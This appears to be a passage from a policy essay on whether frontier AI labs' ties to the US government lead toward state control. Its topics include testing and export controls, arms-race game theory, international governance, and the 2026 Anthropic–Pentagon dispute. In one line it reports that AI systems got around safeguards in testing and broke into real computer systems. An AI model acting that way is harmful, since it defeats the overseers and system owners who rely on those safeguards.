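A president who wanted to take over a frontier lab in 2023 would have found few officials who understood how it trained its models, and few lab employees with security clearances. Cooperation fills these gaps. Lab engineers who work inside an agency learn what it needs, and the agency's staff learn how the models behave. Classified projects require cleared employees and secure rooms. Government testers gain practice measuring models' capabilities before release. By mid-2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary evaluations at the Commerce Department.

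Each of these arrangements has an ordinary explanation, and they make a takeover easier even if nobody planned one. But the Cairo Review sees some signs of planning. It describes the executive order on frontier models that Trump signed in June 2026 as partly groundwork for intervention in a crisis. It also cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which it interprets as contingency planning rather than immediate policy.

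The new offices may also create demand for state control themselves. E-IR notes that intelligence officers, police and soldiers help decide what counts as a threat and compete to have their own solutions adopted. An office that looks for dangerous capabilities will report the ones it finds, and its reports will become arguments for giving it more staff and stronger powers. Later securitization scholars have therefore paid more attention to bureaucratic routine, which can extend state power without any dramatic speech.

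Joint work reduces only some of the difficulties of a takeover. As The Cairo Review points out, the government would still face disputes over compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust law and the Constitution. It would also have to keep the researchers. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard argues that the knowledge of a few hard-to-replace people can separate a frontier lab from an average one. Even if the government bought a lab's shares, some of its employees might resign.

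### How a voluntary step becomes the minimum

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let government scientists test their models. Trump's order of June 2, 2026 went further, asking labs to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before releasing them to other partners. The order said that it created no licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on two Anthropic models. The Internet Governance Project considers these controls exactly the kind of requirement the order had disclaimed.

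The two measures had different legal bases, so voluntary testing did not necessarily cause the June 12 controls. But the controls changed what a lab could expect if it declined to take part. According to the Internet Governance Project, critics called the program voluntary in name only. They argued that none of the three biggest labs could realistically ignore it, and that business customers might refuse to buy a model that had not passed federal review. The Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access and continuous consultation before major launches.

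A lab's offer of early access can become an obligation without any vote in Congress. Once the leading labs provide early access, officials plan their work around it. Rival labs match the offer to avoid looking careless, and a lab that later withdraws seems to have something to hide. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, lists both OpenAI's acceptance of a government-supervised release of GPT-5.6 and the restrictions on Anthropic's models as part of the same movement toward state authority.

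In July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked policymakers to extend existing efforts to monitor model releases. It asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter shows how a program that Washington justified on cybersecurity grounds can acquire a second purpose within two months.

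A later government can reverse a precedent. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules in January 2025, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models at the end of June 2026. But the first reversal did not last, and within about seventeen months Trump was asking for access to the models, which Biden's order had not required. Labs could refuse, at least on paper, so officials had gained a closer view of the models but given up a formal power to compel disclosure.

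### When a takeover becomes the cheapest choice

The simple cost comparison shows how these mechanisms might defeat a lab's good intentions. Suppose that growing reliance on the lab has raised the cost to the state of a refusal from 100 to 400, and that years of joint work have cut the cost of a takeover from 30 to 20. The lab is as cooperative as before, and the other invented numbers stay the same.

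| Cooperative lab | Contract | Coercion | Takeover | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light reliance | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.08 × 100 + 5 = 13 | 30 | Contract |
| Heavy reliance | 0.1 × 400 = 40 | 0.08 × 400 + 5 = 37 | 20 | Takeover |

The state's best option is now to take over a lab that has not provoked it. Most of this change comes from the greater loss from a refusal. If the state would lose 400 from a refusal and still lose 30 from a takeover, a takeover would still be its best option. If it would lose only 100 from a refusal, reducing the loss from a takeover to 20 would make no difference. But a smaller loss from a takeover does lower the level of reliance at which the state would choose one. If that loss is 30, a takeover becomes the best option once the loss from a refusal passes about 313. If it is 20, the threshold falls to 200.

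A loss of 400 would be realistic only if important military operations depended on one lab's model and the Pentagon could not replace it before the damage was done. Competition among the labs makes that unlikely, unless the armed forces have adapted so much software to one model that switching would take months.

A takeover cost of 20 would require that most of the key researchers stay, that the courts either approve the takeover quickly or let it go ahead during the lawsuits, and that compensation look small beside the danger. Clearances and secure buildings help with none of these, but a war might help with all three, since judges and employees may be more willing to accept a takeover in wartime.

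The exact numbers matter less than the calculation's assumption that coercion remains as unreliable as before. That assumption is weak because officials who know a lab well enough to run it can also notice when it evades an order. If coercion failed only 3 percent of the time, its total would be 0.03 × 400 + 5 = 17, which is less than the 20 for a takeover. The lab could also save its contract by reducing its chance of refusal below 5 percent. Dependence and machinery therefore make a better case that the state will tighten its control over private labs than that it will buy them.

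### Who makes the argument

People who think the labs are encouraging state control disagree about what the labs are doing wrong. Paul Triolo, who wrote the analysis in The Cairo Review, blames what they say about AI's dangers and the steps they take in response. He argues that when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability, the company "conceded the central premise behind state control", namely that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. He sees the same concession in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, company rules that require stronger safeguards when a model passes thresholds in hacking, biology, chemistry or AI self-improvement. Once a lab accepts that someone must restrict a model, officials only have to argue that they should be the ones to decide.

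Triolo is right about the premise, but that premise supports regulation better than state ownership. Drug companies accept that nobody should sell an untested medicine, and the United States approves medicines without owning the companies that make them. Triolo himself expects the labs to stay private.

Triolo also gives a sympathetic account of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who rejects comparisons between AI chips and atomic bombs. Huang says he recommends chips to his family and does not recommend atomic bombs to anybody. He has a commercial interest in objecting, but Triolo thinks the comparison could become self-fulfilling by leading both Washington and Beijing to treat AI as a weapons program.

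David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI and crypto czar, is more concerned with voters. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would transfer half the stock of the largest AI companies to a public fund. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks opposed the bill but thought he understood why it appealed even to conservatives. He wrote that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax." He argued that the labs' chief executives had talked up AI's enormous risks without explaining its benefits, and that Altman and Amodei had started to retract their predictions of mass job losses too late to repair public trust.

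Sacks stopped short of supporting it because he feared what the government would do with the technology. He warned that nationalization would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress, and that officials could use AI to rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and monitor Americans. Hours later, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in the companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

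Alex Karp of Palantir agrees with part of this. In the same week, he complained about companies that boast of replacing workers with AI when they may have cut jobs for other reasons, and said their executives might as well sign up to Sanders' manifesto. Karp also recommends serving the military as protection, so his views support both sides of the argument about cooperation.

Fear among voters cannot fully explain the proposals for public shares in AI labs, because a lab's chief executive raised the idea himself. Ma cites a report that Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, more than a year before Sanders announced his bill.

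Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that full state ownership and softer "partnerships" rest on the same mistaken premise, that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He rejects that premise even when AI companies propose it. Once officials share responsibility for a company's success, he expects the company to compete for their favor and seek their protection from new rivals.

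Thierer's historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and prices in the United States. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to reform it, but Kahn concluded that the airlines' influence was so entrenched that the government should abolish the board. The airlines were private companies, so the case supports Thierer's claim that the state and an industry can become too close without a change of ownership.

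Thierer also describes how officials use such influence. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He warns that officials with a similar hold over an AI company could pressure it over its models' outputs. Thierer approvingly quotes Sacks's remark about fusion. Sacks thinks the labs have blundered into trouble, but Thierer's argument implies that the established ones might gain from a closer relationship with the state, at the expense of smaller competitors and the public.

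Critics of military AI, among them the AI Now Institute, also object that labs that invoke an arms race help to lower the standards for using unreliable systems in war. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) concerns the level of risk that governments accept from AI systems, and its subtitle calls the weakening of limits on that risk a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Greater state control would not solve that problem if the officials in charge also wanted the systems sooner.

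### Replies on the labs' behalf

The labs may be right about the danger, and securitization theory does not rule this out. E-IR notes that theorists who study how leaders responded to the Islamic State do not deny that the group attacked Europe. According to Critical Legal Thinking, some critics of the theory even want governments to securitize climate change so that they mobilize enough resources against it. If a model can help someone create a dangerous pathogen, the public needs to know, and tighter state control may be the correct response. The prediction that cooperation hastens nationalization would then be true, but it would not be a criticism of the labs.

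Even a true warning can lead people to accept broader powers than the danger requires. But Floyd's *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* discusses scholars who found that governments in liberal democracies do not always turn to exceptional measures after describing something as a security threat. An alarmed Congress might stay within ordinary politics and pass a testing law with published standards and a right of appeal.

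Defenders of the labs can also argue that silence would not have hidden what the models can do, and the Trump administration's recent behavior supports them. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and Sacks has referred to a "doomer industrial complex". The labs' warnings had evidently persuaded neither man. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the administration's later change of mind to a new frontier model.

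Officials ignored the labs' warnings until they had a capability in front of them, which is the best evidence against giving the labs' rhetoric much of the blame. The rhetoric may still have had an effect, because Anthropic described the model's abilities as dangerous when it announced them, so officials learned of the abilities and the danger together. An ability to find flaws in software can look like a way to repair them or like a weapon, and the company that built the model has some influence over which description officials hear first.

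A lab can warn of AI's dangers without selling to the military, or sell without warning. A lab that published its fears, asked Congress for rules and turned down every Pentagon contract might help get AI treated as a security threat, but no commander would depend on its models. A lab that sold quietly to the armed forces would create that dependence and train staff with security clearances without frightening anyone. Testing agreements give officials expertise and set precedents, but they do not make soldiers rely on a product.

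Anthropic, however, did both, which was riskier than doing either alone. An official who has heard a lab's chief executive compare AI to nuclear weapons, and whose agency uses that lab's model every day, will find it hard to accept that the company may withdraw the model.

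## Whether close ties weaken international and civilian alternatives

Close ties between the labs and the American military could do lasting damage even if Washington never takes over a lab. They might make it harder for countries to agree on common rules for AI, or leave too little money and talent for civilian AI under public control.

### The alternatives at stake

Many proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries with nuclear power are not diverting material to bombs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments might build a similar agency for AI. They would first test frontier models through a network of national institutes, then agree on safeguards, and later send inspectors to data centers. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI.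 A separate agreement would give countries a reason to join by barring them from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules.

Belfield thinks this is feasible partly because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59. The plan assumes that frontier training will keep needing huge concentrations of chips. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms removed that need, or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

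He also proposes a multinational research project, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs together at secure sites. He expects it to be more legitimate and less threatening than a project run by a single state or technology giant. Washington would lead it with the companies as partners, so it would depend on labs that cooperate with the government.

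Publicly run civilian AI is a looser idea, in which governments, alone or in groups, would own computing power and use it for research, hospitals, schools and other public services. In November 2026, participants at a summit in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

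### From a lab contract to an arms race

The argument that the labs endanger these alternatives depends on how rival governments react. When a lab presents AI as a contest with China and sells its models to the Pentagon, Beijing concludes that the lab is part of a national program and tightens its ties to its own companies. Washington takes this as proof that the contest is real. Both governments then become less willing to accept limits or admit inspectors.

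Triolo makes a version of this argument in The Cairo Review. He complains that Anthropic merges two claims: that advanced AI needs strong safety rules, and that American labs should keep a decisive lead over China. In his view, the more dangerous AI appears, the stronger the case for keeping chips from China, and the more reason China has to see American safety standards as a way to shut it out.

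Corin Katzke, who had developed the idea of soft nationalization with Cheng, worked out the underlying theory with Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept for the sake of argument what supporters of a race to superintelligence believe: that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They then argue that these beliefs are reasons not to race.

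If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence, and might attack the project's data centers or chip factories before it was finished. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because rivals would have more reason to attack a project their spies could not get into. If spies did get in, rivals could keep up and the American lead would disappear. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would leave less time to learn how to control the system, and that whoever controlled it could overpower democratic institutions at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their work, warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

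Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. People often describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with invented payoffs, shown below for one of the two states.

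| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, about 11 percent. On these numbers, a Pentagon contract would change Beijing's choice only if it destroyed nearly all of Beijing's trust.

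The numbers make restraint look too easy, however. Being left behind (0) scores only slightly below a race (1), although Katzke and Futerman argue that states regard being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes. If being left behind is worth −20 instead of 0, a state should hold back only when it is more than 72 percent sure that its rival will too. With a threshold that high, even a modest increase in suspicion could start a race.

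The labs' leaders have given rival states some grounds for suspicion. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which called on a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They think statements like this give China and Russia a clear reason to worry about their security.

There is less evidence that Beijing has drawn this conclusion from the labs' contracts. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that at the UN Security Council in September 2026, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, warned countries against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He was objecting to governments forming blocs rather than to companies selling to armies.

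Chinese writing on strategy fits Katzke and Futerman's account better. They report that Chinese strategists emphasize "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on the major powers remaining vulnerable to one another. Strategists who think this way would fear any American system that could disable China's missiles, whether a company or the army built it. That reasoning applies to superintelligence but doesn't necessarily extend to a $200 million contract for prototypes.

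Chinese planners also want AI to be "self-reliant and controllable", which Triolo explains as reducing dependence on foreigners while making sure that the state can govern the most important systems. That looks like hedging, but American restrictions on chip exports would explain it even if the labs did not work with the government. The labs' work with American intelligence may be more provocative than their Pentagon contracts. A Chinese official who read that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency with cyber operations against China could conclude from that alone that the company was part of the American security apparatus.

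### What inspectors would be allowed to see

Military work could obstruct an agreement even if Beijing understood the labs perfectly. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued that arms control is so rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal secrets that would help an enemy. In later work with Tristan Volpe, Vaynman found that treaties are most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not deeply embedded in the armed forces and the economy.

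Military contracts make both conditions harder to meet. If the Pentagon and an insurance company use the same model, an inspector will struggle to classify it as military or civilian. The more the armed forces rely on the model, the more an inspection might reveal about how they fight. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is therefore unlikely to work.

They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because no army or economy depends on it yet and training it would probably require data centers large enough for satellites to see. They suggest keeping the largest training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit one without learning about the other. Labs could do this and keep their Pentagon contracts, but the separation would be easier to arrange before classified work moved into the same buildings.

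Weakening international and civilian alternatives seems a more plausible way for close ties to do harm than changing rivals' perceptions, because it does not depend on how anyone in Beijing views those ties. The concern applies much more to military work than to safety testing. Safety testing may even help the international alternative, because an international agency would need people who know how to test frontier models. Belfield would find them in national institutes such as the American one that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with in 2024.

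Keeping the labs at a distance from the government would not be enough to bring about international control either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares several possible futures. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. It rates the risks of war, loss of control over AI and lasting authoritarian rule as high under an American national project. Under an internationally agreed halt, it rates the risk of authoritarian rule as medium and the other two as low.

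But Barnett and Scher also rated a world of lightly regulated private labs as a high risk for loss of control and for misuse, and a medium risk for war. They do not think this arrangement would be stable, because governments will want more control once AI becomes strategically important. These ratings are judgments by people who favor a halt, but they show that someone can oppose a national project without thinking independent labs are safe. Barnett and Scher also think a country could switch from a national project to an international halt, though they leave open how.

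### What the labs and governments did in 2026

In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, led the American delegation to an AI summit in India. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he called on governments to firmly reject global governance of AI, arguing that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control". He wanted countries to buy the "American AI stack", meaning American chips, models and software, and use it for their own purposes.

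Three months later, possible talks between the United States and China on governing frontier models came up at the presidential summit in Beijing. Triolo says this was mainly because of Anthropic's Mythos model, so a lab's alarming description of its own product helped put AI on the two presidents' agenda. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about an arms race. But Triolo expects major political obstacles to a real dialogue and thinks other countries will have to be involved.

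OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that the United States could use its lead in AI to build a system of global governance. He proposed a body like the IAEA, perhaps with China as a member. It would give Washington and Beijing a place to discuss dangerous capabilities and the timing of model releases before either decided that it had to take control alone. Triolo called the proposal more than a minor change of rhetoric. He thought it implicitly recognized that if Washington treats AI only as something to keep from China, Beijing will see every tie between an American lab and the government as evidence of containment.

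The labs went further in September, when Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", or coordinate a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). On September 23, Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about new threats. Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons and a system for verifying that countries keep their commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

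Kratsios turned them down at the same meeting, saying that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took the opposite view and promised to put a single set of global safety standards at the center of his country's 2027 G20 presidency.

On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its text, published by Élysée as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), starts from the premise that no state, company or international organization can manage the risks alone. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris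 Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting. Neither count includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The companies that signed promised to disclose known risks and to maintain ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. They promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help with sharing information about incidents. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said that it lacked teeth.

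Two weeks later, at the summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with independent oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he described AI as the biggest transfer of power in human history and said governments were too often "playing catch-up". He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press states to meet the deadline.

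### Whether the labs caused the refusal

Kratsios gave much the same answer on joint rules in September as he had in February, even though Anthropic had since withheld a model as too dangerous and the leaders of both labs had asked the world's governments to step in. If the labs were the main reason Washington rejected joint rules, Washington should have softened its position when they asked for them.

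Kratsios's reasons also seem different from those the labs' critics would expect. He objected to bureaucracy and central control and wanted other countries to adopt American products. He did not say that the labs' military work was too secret for inspectors, or that the Pentagon could not do without a particular model. Officials may have had other, undisclosed reasons, but the public ones reflect a general dislike of regulation that the administration had already shown. Vice President JD Vance dismissed safety worries in Paris five months before the Pentagon made its awards to four labs.

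The labs' talk about China is older than that, so it could have helped form the administration's views. But Katzke and Futerman wrote that in late 2024 the dominant view in American politics was already that the country should keep a general technological lead over China. Proposals for a race to superintelligence, they wrote, were gaining influence but had not yet had much effect on military or industrial policy. The labs were therefore telling politicians what most of them already believed, which makes the labs' talk less likely to have been decisive.

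China also had reasons for caution. Fu urged countries to promote open-source models, as Chinese companies do, and said that every country should be free to choose its technology. Kratsios spoke about sovereignty in similar terms, but each man hoped that countries would choose his own side's products.

Of the four labs that received Pentagon awards in July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, while Google and xAI did not. Four companies are too few to prove anything, but there is no sign here that military work by itself keeps a lab from supporting international commitments.

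The labs deserve little credit for signing, however. The declaration required little of them, and a company can safely ask the Security Council for binding rules if it expects the United States to veto them. A lab would show more commitment by using its influence in Washington to argue for inspections, at some risk to its government contracts. Before making their requests in September, the labs had spent years telling officials that America had to stay ahead of China. Officials may have found that message easier to accept because acting on it required less of them.

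The administration does join international statements that don't constrain the labs. On September 2, 2026, it used its G20 presidency to promote *The AI Prosperity Compact* (US Commerce Department, 2026), in which participants voluntarily commit to invest in training workers for jobs that involve AI. The compact contains no common safety rules.

### How other countries responded to American control

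Interest in joint rules grew in the rest of the world while the labs moved closer to the American military. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the main week of the UN General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. That same week, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models crossed dangerous thresholds. Australia, Canada and Germany signed it, but the United States and China did not.

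These countries had also learned how easily they could lose access to American models. After the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. It argues that frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defense, so depending on a foreign government's permission to use it is a security problem.

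Few countries can solve this by building their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China have about 90 percent of the relevant computing power, and the cost of training the leading models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, pool resources with their neighbors, and keep open-weight models in reserve, since no foreign official can turn those off.

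British and American government testers found in July 2026 that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, run with some safeguards disabled, succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3 is a weaker substitute, but it may be good enough for a government that no longer trusts Washington to keep the better models available. Triolo warns that each increase in American leverage over the labs makes Chinese open models more attractive abroad.

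Washington's control over models could therefore divide the world into customers of American and Chinese AI, which would make a common inspection agency harder to establish. It also gives middle-sized countries a reason to build something together. The September call gives a different motive, that AI systems had recently got around safeguards in testing and broken into real computer systems, and does not mention the June restriction. But it asks that every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing, which would make its signatories less dependent on what Washington chose to tell them.

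### Whether civilian AI lost money to defense

Katzke and Futerman warn that a race to build superintelligence could divert resources from civilian uses of AI such as medical research. The Pentagon's contracts with the labs have so far been too small to divert much, since even their combined maximum value is a tiny fraction of the industry's private funding.

Chips and skilled people may be scarcer than money. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute shortages of GPUs and memory chips to the extraordinary investment in frontier AI as a whole, most of which serves commercial customers. A university or health service that cannot get enough chips is therefore competing mainly with the labs' ordinary business.

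American officials also promoted civilian AI. In India, Kratsios urged developing countries to use AI in health care, education, energy and farming. He announced a new World Bank fund to help them do so, and Peace Corps volunteers to help public services use AI. But this help was part of a program to export American products. A country that accepted it could get a useful AI system for its hospitals and still have no publicly owned computing power, and the money would go to the same industry that supplies the Pentagon.

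## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its last two restrictions on military use of Claude, and the company refused. Anthropic had been one of the first frontier labs to work with American defense and intelligence agencies, so the dispute is the best available test of what happens when a cooperative lab refuses a government demand. Much of the detail comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

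### Two limits the Pentagon had lived with

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, about three months before Anthropic announced it. The agency that vets defense contractors spent 18 months examining Anthropic before clearing it to support Top Secret work, and the July 2025 award followed.

By January 2026 Anthropic had widened its exceptions for the military to include offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always banned the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a human decision.

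Both bans were promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce its policy. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the program could not block anything.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Hegseth's January strategy then made the same principle standard for all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans.

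Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language from December 4 until March 4. Amodei argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where a mistake could be so grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

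Given that offer, the dispute does not closely match the hold-up problem Hart and colleagues described. Anthropic was not asking for more money, and it was willing to leave. Michael was worried about a different problem. He said that at the December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. An officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike that arrangement, even if the company always agreed.

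Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, made the general case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argued that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and refuse to do business with it.

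### The ultimatum and the ban

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei after the Pentagon requested a meeting to reach a decision. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats the same day.

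Amodei answered publicly on February 26. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He wrote that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make the company comply if it was unhelpful during those months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. That ban would have covered work unrelated to defense.

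Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began removing Claude within days. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if left in place, would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

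The paperwork came afterward. Michael signed a four-page memorandum on March 2 calling Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat, and Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the Defense Production Act could have compelled

By February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat in favor of the designation, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The threat still matters because the act is the main law a president could use to force a lab to serve the state without buying it. Congress had last extended the act through September 2026.

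Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analyzed the threat the day after Hegseth made it, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). Although he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, he concedes a good deal to the government in this analysis.

The act's first title contains the powers to compel companies. The least controversial is the power to make them fill government orders first, which the government uses regularly, including for software. But this power would have been little use to Hegseth, because it would have given the Pentagon faster service from Claude under the same restrictions.

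The president can also require a company to accept a contract it is capable of fulfilling, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War the government used the allocation power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, found that presidents have barely used that power since, though the Trump and Biden administrations used the act's broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Courts have therefore had few chances to rule on how far these powers go.

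Their reach in this case would have depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the existing model without the two contractual bans, the government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and that the power to set conditions covered the change. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions were part of the service it sold, and that nobody could buy Claude without them. The regulations let a company reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power favored the government in this dispute.

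A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in restrictions would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply. The government could reply that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has been skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers under ambiguous laws, and it recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that reasoning.

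Rozenshtein compared forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in one of those cases refused to order Apple to help, saying that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Pentagon would have had a better case because the FBI was relying on a much weaker law, but a court might still hesitate to make a company build something that conflicts with its product. Anthropic could also have argued that forced retraining violated its right to free speech, though the courts have not settled whether training a model counts as expression.

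Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, called the DPA threat probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history, and described it as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety features. The redesign claim seems too strong. On the undisputed account of the February 24 meeting, Hegseth wanted Anthropic's services without the restrictions, which the company imposed by contract. He may have needed only a change in the contract terms, which is a weaker demand than a redesign.

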